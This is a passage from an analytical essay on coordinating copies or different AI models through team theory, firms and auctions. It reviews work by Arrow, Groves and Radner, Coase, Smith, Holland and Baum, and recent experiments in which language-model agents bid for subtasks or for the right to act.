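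### A team with one goal

Economists have studied groups with a single goal since the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began a scientific study of organisations with the team, which he considered a particularly simple kind. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The two copies of the administrator fit this definition. They want the same thing and would draw the same conclusions from the same papers, but they have read different papers.

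Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, shows what a team with one goal can lose. Each manager knows only how much of their own resource is available and must divide it between a joint product, which needs equal amounts of every resource, and a separate use that is worth less.

Suppose two workers each have between 0 and 10 spare hours, with every amount equally likely and the two amounts independent. Each pair of hours, one from each worker, adds $100 to the value of a joint report. An hour a worker spends alone on something else is worth $30. If they knew each other's hours, both would give the report the smaller of the two amounts. If they don't, a worker with 8 hours may commit them all when the other has only 3, wasting 5 hours.

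Arrow proves that the best each worker can do without communicating is to contribute everything up to a fixed limit, which is the same for both. For two workers the limit *y* satisfies

*P*₁(*y*) × *P*₂(*y*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*y*).

Here *P*ᵢ(*y*) is the chance that worker *i* has more than *y* hours, and *w*ᵢ is the value of that worker's hour elsewhere as a share of the joint value. For both workers, *w*ᵢ is 0.3. The left side is the chance that raising the limit slightly will produce more of the report. The right side is the other work the team can expect to give up. With these numbers the equation becomes (1 − *y*/10)² = 0.6 × (1 − *y*/10), so the limit is 4 hours.

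Arrow also lets the managers send partial information to a centre, which works out a new limit and sends it back. Suppose each worker reports only whether they have more than 5 hours. The limit is then 7 hours if both do, 2 if neither does, and about 2.9 if only one does.

| What the workers do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Spend all their hours on separate work | $300 |
| Follow the 4-hour limit without communicating | $369 |
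| Each send one yes-or-no message, then follow the new limit | $396 |
| Tell each other exactly how many hours they have | $433 |

A shared goal doesn't remove all the inefficiency. Neither worker is selfish, and they agree about all the probabilities, but without communicating they get only about half of the possible gain from working together. More labour wouldn't help them unless it let them learn each other's hours.

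Being copies does help in one way, because workers who know that they reason alike can each work out the 4-hour limit and expect the other to do the same. If each instead assumed that the other would commit every hour they had, both would set their limit at 7 hours, and the expected value would drop to $351.

However, Arrow's example doesn't favour prices. The supplies are fixed, so as soon as a centre announces prices, all the managers report everything they have. The usual price method therefore takes as much communication as sending all the information, while a yes-or-no message gets nearly three-quarters of the gain.

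Prices do better in a team model by Groves and Radner (1972), in which one manager allocates resources among many enterprises. They show that a single exchange of prices and demands does as well as giving the resource manager complete information and telling the enterprise managers how much of each resource there is. With many enterprises, the result is close to the best that any amount of communication could achieve. Wentworth said that economists use rival goals to justify prices even though prices don't seem to need them, and he called this a gap in the theory. Groves and Radner had partly filled this gap fifty years earlier.

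But when the enterprise managers in this model make the best decisions for the team, they don't maximise profits. The two workers who share eleven hours show how this can happen. At $4 an hour, worker 1 asks for 6 hours and worker 2 for 8. If the centre already knows that their marginal values fall by $1 and $2 with each hour, it can work out everything else from these requests and immediately assign 4 hours and 7 hours. Both workers have to accept less time than would be most profitable at the announced price. The centre is using the price as a question. Copies are well suited to this because one copy has a good idea of how another's work would suffer from having less time.

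Rival interests would disrupt this arrangement. If worker 1 claims that every hour is worth $3 more than it is, the centre assigns worker 1 an extra hour. Worker 1's output rises from $32 to $37.50, but worker 2's falls from $91 to $84, so the total is $1.50 lower. A worker who cares only about their own output will therefore lie. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves looked for ways to pay people with aims of their own so that they would behave as a team. Paying worker 1 the value of both outputs would work here, because worker 1 would then earn $123 by telling the truth and $121.50 by lying. Copies with one goal already care about the total, so they don't need such payments, as Dai said, but they still have to exchange information.

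### Why firms use orders

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why anyone sets up a firm if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using prices has a cost, because people have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employer can instead hire somebody under one general contract and then tell them what to do. Coase argued that a firm grows until arranging one more transaction inside it costs as much as arranging it through the market.

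This partly contradicts Dai, who said it would be puzzling for large firms to exist if everyone wanted the same thing. Finding the right price takes effort even among people who trust each other completely, and that alone could be a reason to give orders. But copies with one goal could skip the haggling that makes up much of negotiation. Shared goals therefore make prices easier to use, but they also make it safer to rely on the reports that an order-giver needs. We can't tell from Coase's argument which change is larger.

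In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Herbert Simon thought economists paid too little attention to how much economic activity happens without prices. He imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the economy through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green. Inside a firm, people follow instructions and shared rules, and they respond to quantities, as when a warehouse sends more goods because a shop's stock is low. Simon also argued that employees often come to identify with their organisation and do much more for its goals than their pay can explain.

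This is encouraging for decomposition, because it suggests that large groups can do complicated work under direction when their members broadly share a goal. It also fits with Weitzman's remark that private companies almost never run themselves on internal prices. But companies operate within markets. A firm can look up what steel costs, and it will lose money if it makes something nobody wants. A tree of copies answering a question has neither of these aids unless somebody supplies them.

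In Wentworth's experience, a shared goal isn't enough. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Dai replied, fairly, that even in a friendly company people have some interests of their own, so it's hard to tell how many of the problems would remain among copies. Wentworth accepted that copies have one real advantage. An organisation has to teach an elaborate way of working to every new employee, while the designer of a tree can develop it once and give it to every copy. If a proposal depended on this advantage, he thought someone should test it on people first.

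### Markets as evidence that problems can be split

Wentworth also noted that competitive markets are examples of successful decomposition. When many sellers offer interchangeable products, the market corresponds to a good way of splitting some production problem into parts that people can work on separately. A canner can buy tin from a miner without either knowing how to do the other's job. Production lines work for the same reason.

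This doesn't show that people can split every problem this way. Markets with interchangeable products exist where somebody has already found a good place to divide the work. An engineer in the same discussion described projects where the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes showed that the team had misunderstood what its users wanted. The engineers had to explain things to each other constantly, because nobody could tell in advance whose knowledge a problem would need. Wentworth concluded that one indivisible subproblem could spoil a whole project. That is a little too strong, since an asker could give the whole subproblem to one worker, but factored cognition rules this out if the subproblem won't fit into a small, self-contained task.

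Another of Wentworth's examples describes a problem that markets haven't solved either. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract but needs a lawyer who knows the law, and the lawyer doesn't fully know what she wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than a separate owner and lawyer working together, even if the lawyer means well. Owners already hire lawyers in a market, and anyone who found a way to combine their knowledge could make a lot of money, yet the problem has lasted for centuries.

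Dai is right that copies with one goal would escape a large class of problems that economists have studied, and that the record of human organisations isn't enough to show that HCH would fail. Wentworth is also right that such copies would still lose value by not knowing what the others had learned, though team theory supports this more firmly than his own examples do. Neither of them shows that copies should compete for work. A tree of copies could coordinate without buying or selling, either by exchanging prices, as Groves and Radner's managers do, or by using fixed limits and yes-or-no messages. The case for real bidding is stronger when the workers are different models, because the asker then can't judge their abilities by its own.

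## Assigning subtasks by bids instead of orders

An asker whose workers are different models has to decide which one gets each subtask. If the asker gives orders, as the orchestrator did in the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested, it needs its own estimate of each worker's abilities and cost. If the workers bid, the asker announces the subtask, each worker reports its chance of success and the cost of the attempt, and the asker only has to compare the bids. Bidding helps only if the workers judge their own suitability better than the asker would.

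### From contracts to prices

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers in a network could hand out work among themselves by a kind of tendering. In his example, the network maps road traffic over a large area. Some computers have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. A contract between them goes like this:

1. A computer with a task, called the manager, announces it to the others. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (such as having a sensor in a certain area), the information a bid should include, and a deadline.
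2. Each computer that meets the conditions compares the announcement with others it has received. Sensor computers prefer the nearest manager, so they wait until just before the deadline in case a nearer one turns up.
3. An idle computer sends a bid that gives its position and lists its sensors.
4. The manager picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a good variety of sensors, and tells each one which sensors to use.
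5. The winners, called contractors, do the work and send back reports. A contractor can also split its task and become the manager for the parts.

The bids describe what each bidder can do and contain no prices. The manager still makes the final choice, but the contractors choose too, and their criteria may differ from the manager's. Here the manager selects for sensors that are spread out, while each contractor selects for a short distance to the manager.

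The manager can also learn from a lack of bids. In Smith's system, it can ask the others to reply at once if they are busy, don't meet the conditions, or prefer other tasks, and then wait or loosen the conditions. In the test market that Liu and colleagues built for AI agents, a task that attracts no bids goes into a pool where its reward rises until an agent accepts it. The final reward shows how unattractive the task was, but not why.

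*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) uses prices in place of these descriptions. Programs act as consumers and producers in an artificial economy, with one auction for each good. A program's bid for a good lists how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming the other prices stay fixed. The auction finds the price at which supply equals demand, and the programs revise their bids for other goods accordingly. Wellman shows that this process converges if a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. That condition excludes goods that are worth more together, as many subquestions are. The programmer also has to decide what the goods are, which programs trade them and how those programs bid before the market can start.

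### What bids are worth if workers know their limits

Fradkin and Krishnan use a small model to show when bidding beats giving orders. A buyer values a finished task at *v* and has two possible agents, a cheap one called L and a better but more expensive one called H. An agent's suitability for a task is the sum of its general ability and a random element that differs from task to task. The agent succeeds if this sum is at least as great as the task's difficulty.

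Write *p* for an agent's chance of success and *c* for its cost. Giving every task to one agent is worth *vp* − *c* on average. The buyer can also pay both to try and use whichever answer works. If their chances are independent, that is worth

*v*[1 − (1 − *p*ʟ)(1 − *p*ʜ)] − *c*ʟ − *c*ʜ.

In the market, each agent finds out before bidding whether it can do the task. L wins whenever it can do it, because it is cheaper. H wins when L can't do it and H can. If neither can, nobody gets the task and the buyer spends nothing. The market is therefore worth

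*p*ʟ(*v* − *c*ʟ) + (1 − *p*ʟ)*p*ʜ(*v* − *c*ʜ).

Suppose the task is worth $10, L costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and H costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time.

| How the buyer assigns the task | Chance of success | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to L | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Always to H | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| To both at once | 90% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| To L, then to H if L fails | 90% | $2.50 | $6.50 |
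| By bids | 90% | $1.70 | $7.30 |

The fourth row isn't in Fradkin and Krishnan's model, but it matters for judging the fifth. Trying the cheap agent first takes longer but needs no bids, only a way to tell that L has failed. The model's contract needs that check too, because it pays only for success. Compared with always using H, trying L first leaves the buyer $1.50 better off, and bidding leaves the buyer $2.30 better off. The 80-cent difference is what the buyer would otherwise spend on failed attempts.

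The result depends on agents knowing whether they can do the task. If L always says it can, it wins every time, and the market is worth only $4, less than the buyer would get by ordering H to do everything.

Agents might also sometimes be wrong. Suppose each agent's yes or no is correct with probability *q*, whether or not it can do the task, and the buyer believes the answers. With the same numbers, the market is worth 8.1*q* − 0.8 dollars. It does better than always using H if *q* is above about 72%, and better than trying L first if *q* is above about 90%.

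Fradkin and Krishnan say that in practice an agent needs only a signal that adds to what the buyer already knows. They consider the objection that there is little private information, since only a few companies make the leading models and anyone can test them. They answer that even someone who knows a model well can't fully predict which tasks it will manage, and that other people's agents may have tools and stored data that the buyer can't see. The second answer is stronger, because the first shows only that success is hard to predict, and it may be just as hard for the model as for the buyer.

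### How well six models judged themselves

To test how well models can predict their own performance, Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. These are real problems reported in open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a fix works. Before attempting each task, the model read it and estimated its chance of success in a single try and the number of tokens it would use.

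| Model | Actual success rate | Average stated chance | Tokens used for each token estimated | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 31.1 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 2.4 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 2.9 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 1.5 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 8.6 | −0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 10.9 | −0.305 |

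The skill column comes from the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A model would get a skill of zero by stating its overall success rate as the probability for every task. Only the two Claude models scored above zero, and only slightly.

The models were about equally good at the tasks but differed widely in confidence, which would badly distort an auction. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated one in which each model bids alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. There is a $2 penalty for failure, so the bid at which a model expects to break even is

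(token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

At its average confidence, Gemini would bid about 15 cents plus a little for tokens. GPT-5.2 would bid more than $1.16, which is above every possible maximum. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks.

The researchers then gave each model a card with its past success rate, its usual over- or underconfidence, and, where there was enough data, its record on the same software project. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But skill rose only from −0.107 to −0.022, so the models still did slightly worse than if they had each stated their average success rate. The card contained only what a buyer with good records would already know. In a market, bids should also reflect the particulars of the task, and these bids did so very little.

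Other tests are a little more favourable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short Python tasks, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Only the Claude models improved at this from one version to the next, so newer models won't necessarily bid well.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, acting in a simulated household. Early in a run, their confidence separated tasks they would finish from tasks they wouldn't with a score of about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task were only 0.61 and 0.46. Their confidence mostly reflected how hard the task was, which an asker might also be able to judge.

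A bidder also has less information than an agent that has started work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers estimates based on the task description, a partial record of the work, or a proposed repair, but a bidder usually has only the description.

All six models in the table also underestimated their token use, and so their costs, GPT-5.2-pro by a third and Gemini by a factor of 31. The paper gives the typical ratio of estimated to actual use as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another, so the overall size of the error is unclear. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecasts during the run because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, which makes the total hard to predict before the work is finished. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid a schedule instead of one price, such as a 50% chance of success for $1 and 70% for $3.

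### Fifty tasks and a router

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for actual work on 50 of the tasks. Each bid named a price, a chance of success and a completion time. A program then scored it as

*p* × (value of the task − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected running cost,

and gave the task to the highest scorer. If that model failed, a different one got a second try. The people running the experiment paid all the computing costs, so a model that bid badly lost no money of its own.

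This market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two tries. The difference could come from the bidding or from having six different models. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the bidding with a central router, GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks, cost hints and summaries of each worker's reputation, then assigned the work.

| Who chose the worker | Tasks solved out of 50 |
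|---|---|
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Bids, with each model told its past record | 28 |

The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, more than the gap between the router and either run. The experiment therefore can't show that the router was better, or that knowing their records helped the models bid, but it gives some reason to doubt that bidding had a large advantage. The market also used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2 alone, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding.

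Being able to run tests and revise a repair mattered more than which model did the work. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could do both, which the market didn't allow. All six models date from the second half of 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the best current models would bid.

### Lies and honest mistakes

A bid can be wrong because the worker is lying or because it is mistaken. A good payment rule can remove the reason to lie. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) scores each bid as the value of the task times the stated chance of success, minus the stated cost. The highest score wins. The winner receives the full value of the task if the buyer accepts the work and nothing otherwise. In either case, the winner pays the buyer the second-highest score.

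With the earlier numbers, H scores 10 × 0.8 − 3 = 5 and L scores 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, so H wins. Before its own costs, H gains $6 if it succeeds and loses $4 if it fails, for an average gain of $4. Subtracting its $3 cost leaves an average profit of $1. If L falsely claims a 90% chance of success, it scores 8 and wins. It then gains $5 half the time and loses $5 half the time, so after spending $1 on the work, it loses $1 on average by lying.

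But if L sincerely estimates its chance at 90%, it makes the same bid and takes the same loss, and the wrong agent does the work. Copies that share a goal have no reason to lie, but they can still make this mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested their auction with eleven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It beat five central routers on all six sets of questions, by a clear margin in programming and a tiny one in some others. A small network trained on each model's past results, not the model itself, estimated the model's chances of success. The auction improved further when bidders could also look up results on similar past questions, but a central router could have used the same results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good forecasts help than that private knowledge does.

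*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects the models' own estimates of how likely they are to be right. If a model reports 90% confidence on a certain kind of question but has been right only 70% of the time when it did so, the auction should treat its 90% as roughly 70%. The auction did better than a single model on all five benchmarks with this correction, but worse on four of them without it. On mathematics problems with pictures, for example, the single model scored 53.3%, the uncorrected auction 49.3% and the corrected one 55.3%.

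Some of the gains are too small to mean much. The 3.8-point gain on a 30-problem mathematics competition is about one problem. The largest gain, 8.7 points, came on questions about scientific papers, where one model was better at finding the right figure and the other at reasoning about it. The auction gave 81% of the searching to the model that was better at finding figures.

This correction needs records of similar questions with known answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained it mainly on competition problems, it added only 0.2 points on scientific programming. Someone who decomposes a question because nobody can check the whole answer may still be able to check many of the smaller answers and build a record from them. But the correction also returns part of the judgement to the centre, which has to know how far to trust each worker.

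### Bidding with a plan

A worker can also show how it would do the job instead of saying how likely it is to succeed. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, had four versions of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, compete for search and programming tasks:

1. Each model writes a short plan.
2. A formula estimates the cost from the plan's length and the model's price per token, since longer plans tend to mean longer and less reliable work.
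3. All four models, including the plan's writer, score the plan from 0 to 5. The formula combines these scores with a measure of how varied the plan's wording is, and picks the plan with the best balance of value and cost.
4. Models cheaper than the provisional winner see winning and losing plans from similar past tasks, and may submit a better plan.
5. The final winner carries out its plan.

The smallest model did nearly as well as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but it solved only about a fifth as many of the tasks that take up to an hour, so it matters which model gets a task. On search tasks, the auction raised the success rate from 63.8% for the largest model alone to 67.3% and cut the average price per token by 42%. On programming tasks, it raised the success rate from 58.4% to 61.1% and cut the price by 25%. The bidding took less than 1% of the total computation.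 Routers given only the task description did no better than the largest model.

The plans seem to have helped because they exposed mistakes before the work began. The largest model sometimes planned to answer from memory when it should have searched, or left out a simple check that a smaller model included. Other models can detect overconfidence in a plan even if the model that wrote it does not.

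Fradkin and Krishnan object that this isn't really a market, because the agents don't put a price on their own chances and costs. That is true, and nobody gets paid either. A central formula selects the worker, but it uses information that the workers supply. That information may be more useful to an asker than a price, as long as the worker's advantage shows in the plan. Tacit knowledge might not show there, since a technician who can hear that a pump is about to fail may write the same plan as one who can't. All four models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether better plans would help much in choosing among those.

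### Who writes the subtask

In all these schemes, bids decide who does a subtask after something or someone other than the bidders has written it. The tasks in Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment came from people who had reported faults. In *Agora*, a planning model splits the question into at most four steps, or the benchmark supplies the steps. If the hospital's administrator asks only how often the scanner breaks down, an auction may find the best worker to answer, but it doesn't change the question.

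Smith's contractors have slightly more freedom. They can split a task their own way, and a bidder can say it needs more information to do the job. But the manager specifies what a bid should contain, so that bidders leave out everything else. Smith counts this as an advantage because it keeps messages short. It also means that a bidder has no obvious place, such as a free-text proposal or a plan, to say that the manager is asking the wrong question.

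Smith thought his protocol best suited to problems that split into a hierarchy of fairly independent tasks, and Zhou and colleagues merge closely connected steps before auctioning them. Both approaches therefore depend on someone finding a good way to divide the problem, as factored cognition does. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies a different kind of market to language models. Agents bid for the right to take the next step, and nobody has to write the subtasks beforehand.

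## Auctioning the right to act, with no one planning the steps

Auctions that decide the next step are much older than language models. In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland built systems out of many simple rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Rules whose conditions held bid against each other for the right to act. Holland needed a way to reward rules that did something useful long before the system reached its goal. His solution was the bucket brigade. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the winner of the previous one.

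### Paying the previous winner

Suppose three agents act one after another. They bid 2, 5 and 8 for their turns, and the last one finishes a task worth 10. The first agent has nobody before it to pay, so its bid goes to the house, the system that runs the auction.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to the house | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 to A | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 to B | 10 for the finished task | 2 |

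The gains add up to 8 and the house keeps 2, which accounts for the whole reward.

At first only C's step brings in any money. After C has finished the task a few times, it can afford to bid for any state from which it can finish again. C's bids pay whoever leaves the problem in such a state, so B starts to profit, and B's bids then make A's step profitable. B can profit without knowing what the task is for, as long as another agent pays 8 for the state it leaves behind.

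Suppose a fourth agent, D, outbids B with 6 and makes a change that no other agent can build on. D pays 6 to A and receives nothing, while A gains 4 from the sale even though the task fails. If D keeps doing this, it runs out of money and stops winning auctions. D would lose just as much if its change were valuable but no other agent could tell. The hospital technician would run this risk with her page about the spare part.

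The payment rule also limits which sequences can last. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that agents go broke unless the agents that follow them bid more on average. For example, if a check bids 9 and the next agent bids 5, the check loses 4 every time, however useful it is. A person writing such rules by hand could easily cause this loss by giving an urgent check a high bid so that it runs first.

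### The Hayek machine

Holland's systems never linked rules into chains that solved interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic blame unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and usually shared any reward, so a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it hindered the solution.

A later version of Baum's Hayek program auctions the whole problem to one agent at a time. Only the owner may change the problem or collect the money it pays. Sales are voluntary, because an owner who doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else and pay itself. Sales only move money between agents, so the agents as a group can gain only what comes in from outside. If they all refuse unprofitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing that amount.

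The agents start as random computer code. Before each auction, an agent simulates running its code, estimates the value of the resulting state, and bids that amount or all the money it has, whichever is less. An agent that grows rich enough creates an altered copy of itself, gives it some starting money, and usually takes a tenth of the copy's profits. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

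In the main test, the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks one at a time among three stacks. They earned a reward only for a complete copy. The economy learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods got no further than 8. (In some runs, the agents could use a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct.)

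Baum and Durdanovic also tested the system with its rules changed. When they picked winners at random, giving higher bidders a better chance, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. When the rules let agents create money, agents learned to do that instead of solving hard problems. When money left the system too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

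This is good evidence that a long sequence of steps can arise without anyone planning it, and that the details of ownership and payment matter. It is less relevant to dispersed knowledge because all the agents can inspect the same blocks.

### Second prices and clones

Under Holland's rule, winners pay what they bid, so they have a reason to bid low. If C's nearest rival bids 5, C would rather bid just over 5 than 8. But then B earns only about 5 for a state that is worth more, and has less reason to produce it. Chang and colleagues therefore used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. C can then bid the full value without paying more.

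This creates a new problem, because the previous winner still receives the highest bid. B gets 8 while C pays 5, and no one pays the other 3. C could bid 100 and still pay 5, and earlier agents would then compete to reach a state worth far less than that. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they give every agent at least one clone. An agent and its clone value each state equally, so the top two bids should match, and the winner pays what the previous winner receives.

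They prove that the agents are then in a Nash equilibrium (no agent can gain by changing only its own bid) if each bids the total reward it can expect when it acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Baum had already observed that such bids would lead to the best sequence of steps. But the proof doesn't show that agents will learn to bid this way, and without clones there can also be equilibria in which the wrong agent acts. Suppose one agent values a turn at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first agent gets the turn even though it values it less, and neither can do better by changing its bid alone.

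Competition from clones also shows that the gains of 3, 3 and 2 don't measure what A, B and C contributed. If C had an equally good rival, the two would bid each other up to 10. B could then sell for 10, so B and its rivals would also bid up to 10, and so would A and its rivals. No agent would gain anything and the house would keep the whole reward, although the task would still need all three steps. The payments assign credit only in the sense that they show how much each state is worth to agents who can continue from it. This is enough to choose the next step, but not to judge how much each agent contributed.

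Chang and colleagues tested this on small problems. In one, agents moved along a line of six positions and earned a reward only at the right end. Groups without clones failed to find the best route, and when payments didn't balance, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. In another, agents had to undo the rotation and shift of a handwritten digit so that a separate program could recognise it. Their final average reward was 0.933 out of 1. The researchers had fixed in advance what each agent could do to the picture, so the agents learned only when to bid.

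### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) run a bucket brigade among language-model agents. The agents all use the same model, whose parameters never change, but they have different prompts and, in some tasks, different tools. Each agent has a prompt for deciding when to act, another for deciding what to do, a bid, and some money.

1. At each step, every agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether it is eligible to act.
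2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins. It acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first.
3. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the reward.
4. Agents pay rent from time to time, so even those that never win eventually run out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents.
5. The system adds new agents. Some are altered copies of the richest agent, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed.

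The system sets each agent's bid only once, when the agent is first eligible. The bid is slightly higher than its rivals' bids, so the newcomer wins a trial. An agent that bids too much loses money and disappears, while one that bids too little makes a profit until a newcomer, perhaps its own offspring, outbids it. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of acting, as long as payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. They also tried letting the language model choose bids, but fixed bids worked best.

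After training, payments stop and the bids are fixed, so the auction becomes a priority list in which the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. What an agent notices about the case at hand can affect whether it decides it is eligible, but not how much it bids.

The researchers also supplied part of the plan. For mathematics, they started with a planner that proposes the next step, an executor that carries it out, and a verifier that checks it. But they left the order of turns largely open, and it changed during training. One early science problem took ten turns by agents in five roles, while a later one took three, by a planner, an executor and an agent that wrote the answer.

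### Best runs and average runs

The five tasks were competition mathematics, questions about company filings, open-ended scientific problems, the design of computations for an AI chip, and a program for sending data cheaply between cloud providers. Higher scores are better on the first three tasks, but the figures for the last two are costs, so lower is better.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best | One agent with full access | Other comparison |
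|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% | – |
| Company filings | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% (debate among agents) |
| Science | 8.5% | 20.0% | – | 1.8% average, 5.0% best (GEA) |
| Chip design | 39.3 | – | 43.1 | 80.2 (DOSA, a specialised method) |
| Cloud transfers | $673 | $657 | – | $930 (OpenEvolve) |

GEA is a method in which agents with full access improve by sharing experience, and OpenEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps promising versions.

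The paper's headline result is that economic organisation raised accuracy in mathematics from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the 51.9% of one agent that could attempt whole problems. But 57.0% comes from the best run, and the average is 43.9%, eight points below the single agent. This is disclosed in the text and in the table of ablations (tests that remove or change one part), but not in the main results table. The single agent's 51.9% is an officially reported score for the model, so it may not have been measured under the same conditions. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports 45.1% for the economy and 44.3% for the single agent, with no separate average. If 45.1% is also from a best run, the economy's average could easily be lower than the single agent's score.

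An average of 43.9% is still a large improvement on 15.9%. The agents started from a low base partly because the researchers let each one write only a short output, so the economy overcame much of a handicap they had imposed.

The results on company filings come from just 20 test questions. The economy's average lead is one and a half questions over the single agent and half a question over debate. In one place, the paper gives the economy's score as 60.0%, which matches neither its average nor its best score. The science test also has 20 questions, and the best score there is the highest from several checks of the agents during training.

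The chip design and cloud transfer results are more convincing. In chip design, though, most of the improvement over DOSA came from using a language model at all, since a single agent had already cut the cost from 80.2 to 43.1. For cloud transfers, the paper describes $673 as an average in one place and as the best result in another, but either way it is far below $930.

### Whether the auction or the new prompts did the work

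On company filings, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without altered copies of rich agents, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing new prompts and keeping the good ones. But Qi and colleagues don't explain how agents took turns without auctions, and agents' survival may still have depended on their money.

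Changing the payments lowered the average mathematics score only a little. It was 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with a fifth of the reward and 40.9% with four times the reward. Qi and colleagues present these drops as a sign that the balance between payments matters, and the best scores did fall by 10 points or more. Judging by the averages, though, a fairly rough balance seems to be enough.

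A planner could read every prompt in the economy, since they are all text for the same model. In the test on company filings, the agents depended on each other because the researchers gave each agent only one of four tools. No agent started with a fact that a planner would have had trouble getting.

The prompts came to contain know-how that nobody had written into them at the start. In the cloud task, the agent that requested resource-intensive evaluations learned to run lighter checks on the code first. In science, one executor's descendants learned to count equations against unknowns and to substitute results back into the original equations. This family was involved in nine of the eleven successes during training. As its prompts took over more of the checking, separate verifiers sometimes stopped volunteering. Know-how was therefore concentrating in one family of agents instead of staying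 spread among many.

This is discovery in Hayek's sense, because the agents found something out by competing. But other kinds of trial and error can do that too. The cloud task gives the best evidence that a market searches better, because it compares the economy with OpenEvolve, which also learns from its attempts. The economy ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but one episode could include more than 20 turns, so the economy may not have used less computation.

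Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all four tools would take over the economy for company filings. Its family grew briefly, then shrank back to one agent, while the specialists in searching filings and in searching the web each grew to between five and eight. They think the generalist's prompt became too full of instructions for every kind of work. If so, dividing the work can help even when one agent has access to everything, though an asker could also get this benefit by writing narrow prompts.

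### Agents with skills of their own

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, go further by giving each agent its own copy of a model and training the copies separately. At every turn, the agents make new bids between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. The bid is also the share of its later earnings that the agent passes back to the previous one. If *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and *b*ₜ the winning bid, the value that reaches that turn is

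*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁*v*ₜ₊₁,

and the agent keeps (1 − *b*ₜ)*v*ₜ. With winning bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a final reward of 10, the last agent keeps 2 and passes back 8. The middle agent keeps 4 and passes back 4. The first keeps 3.2, and the system discards the remaining 0.8.

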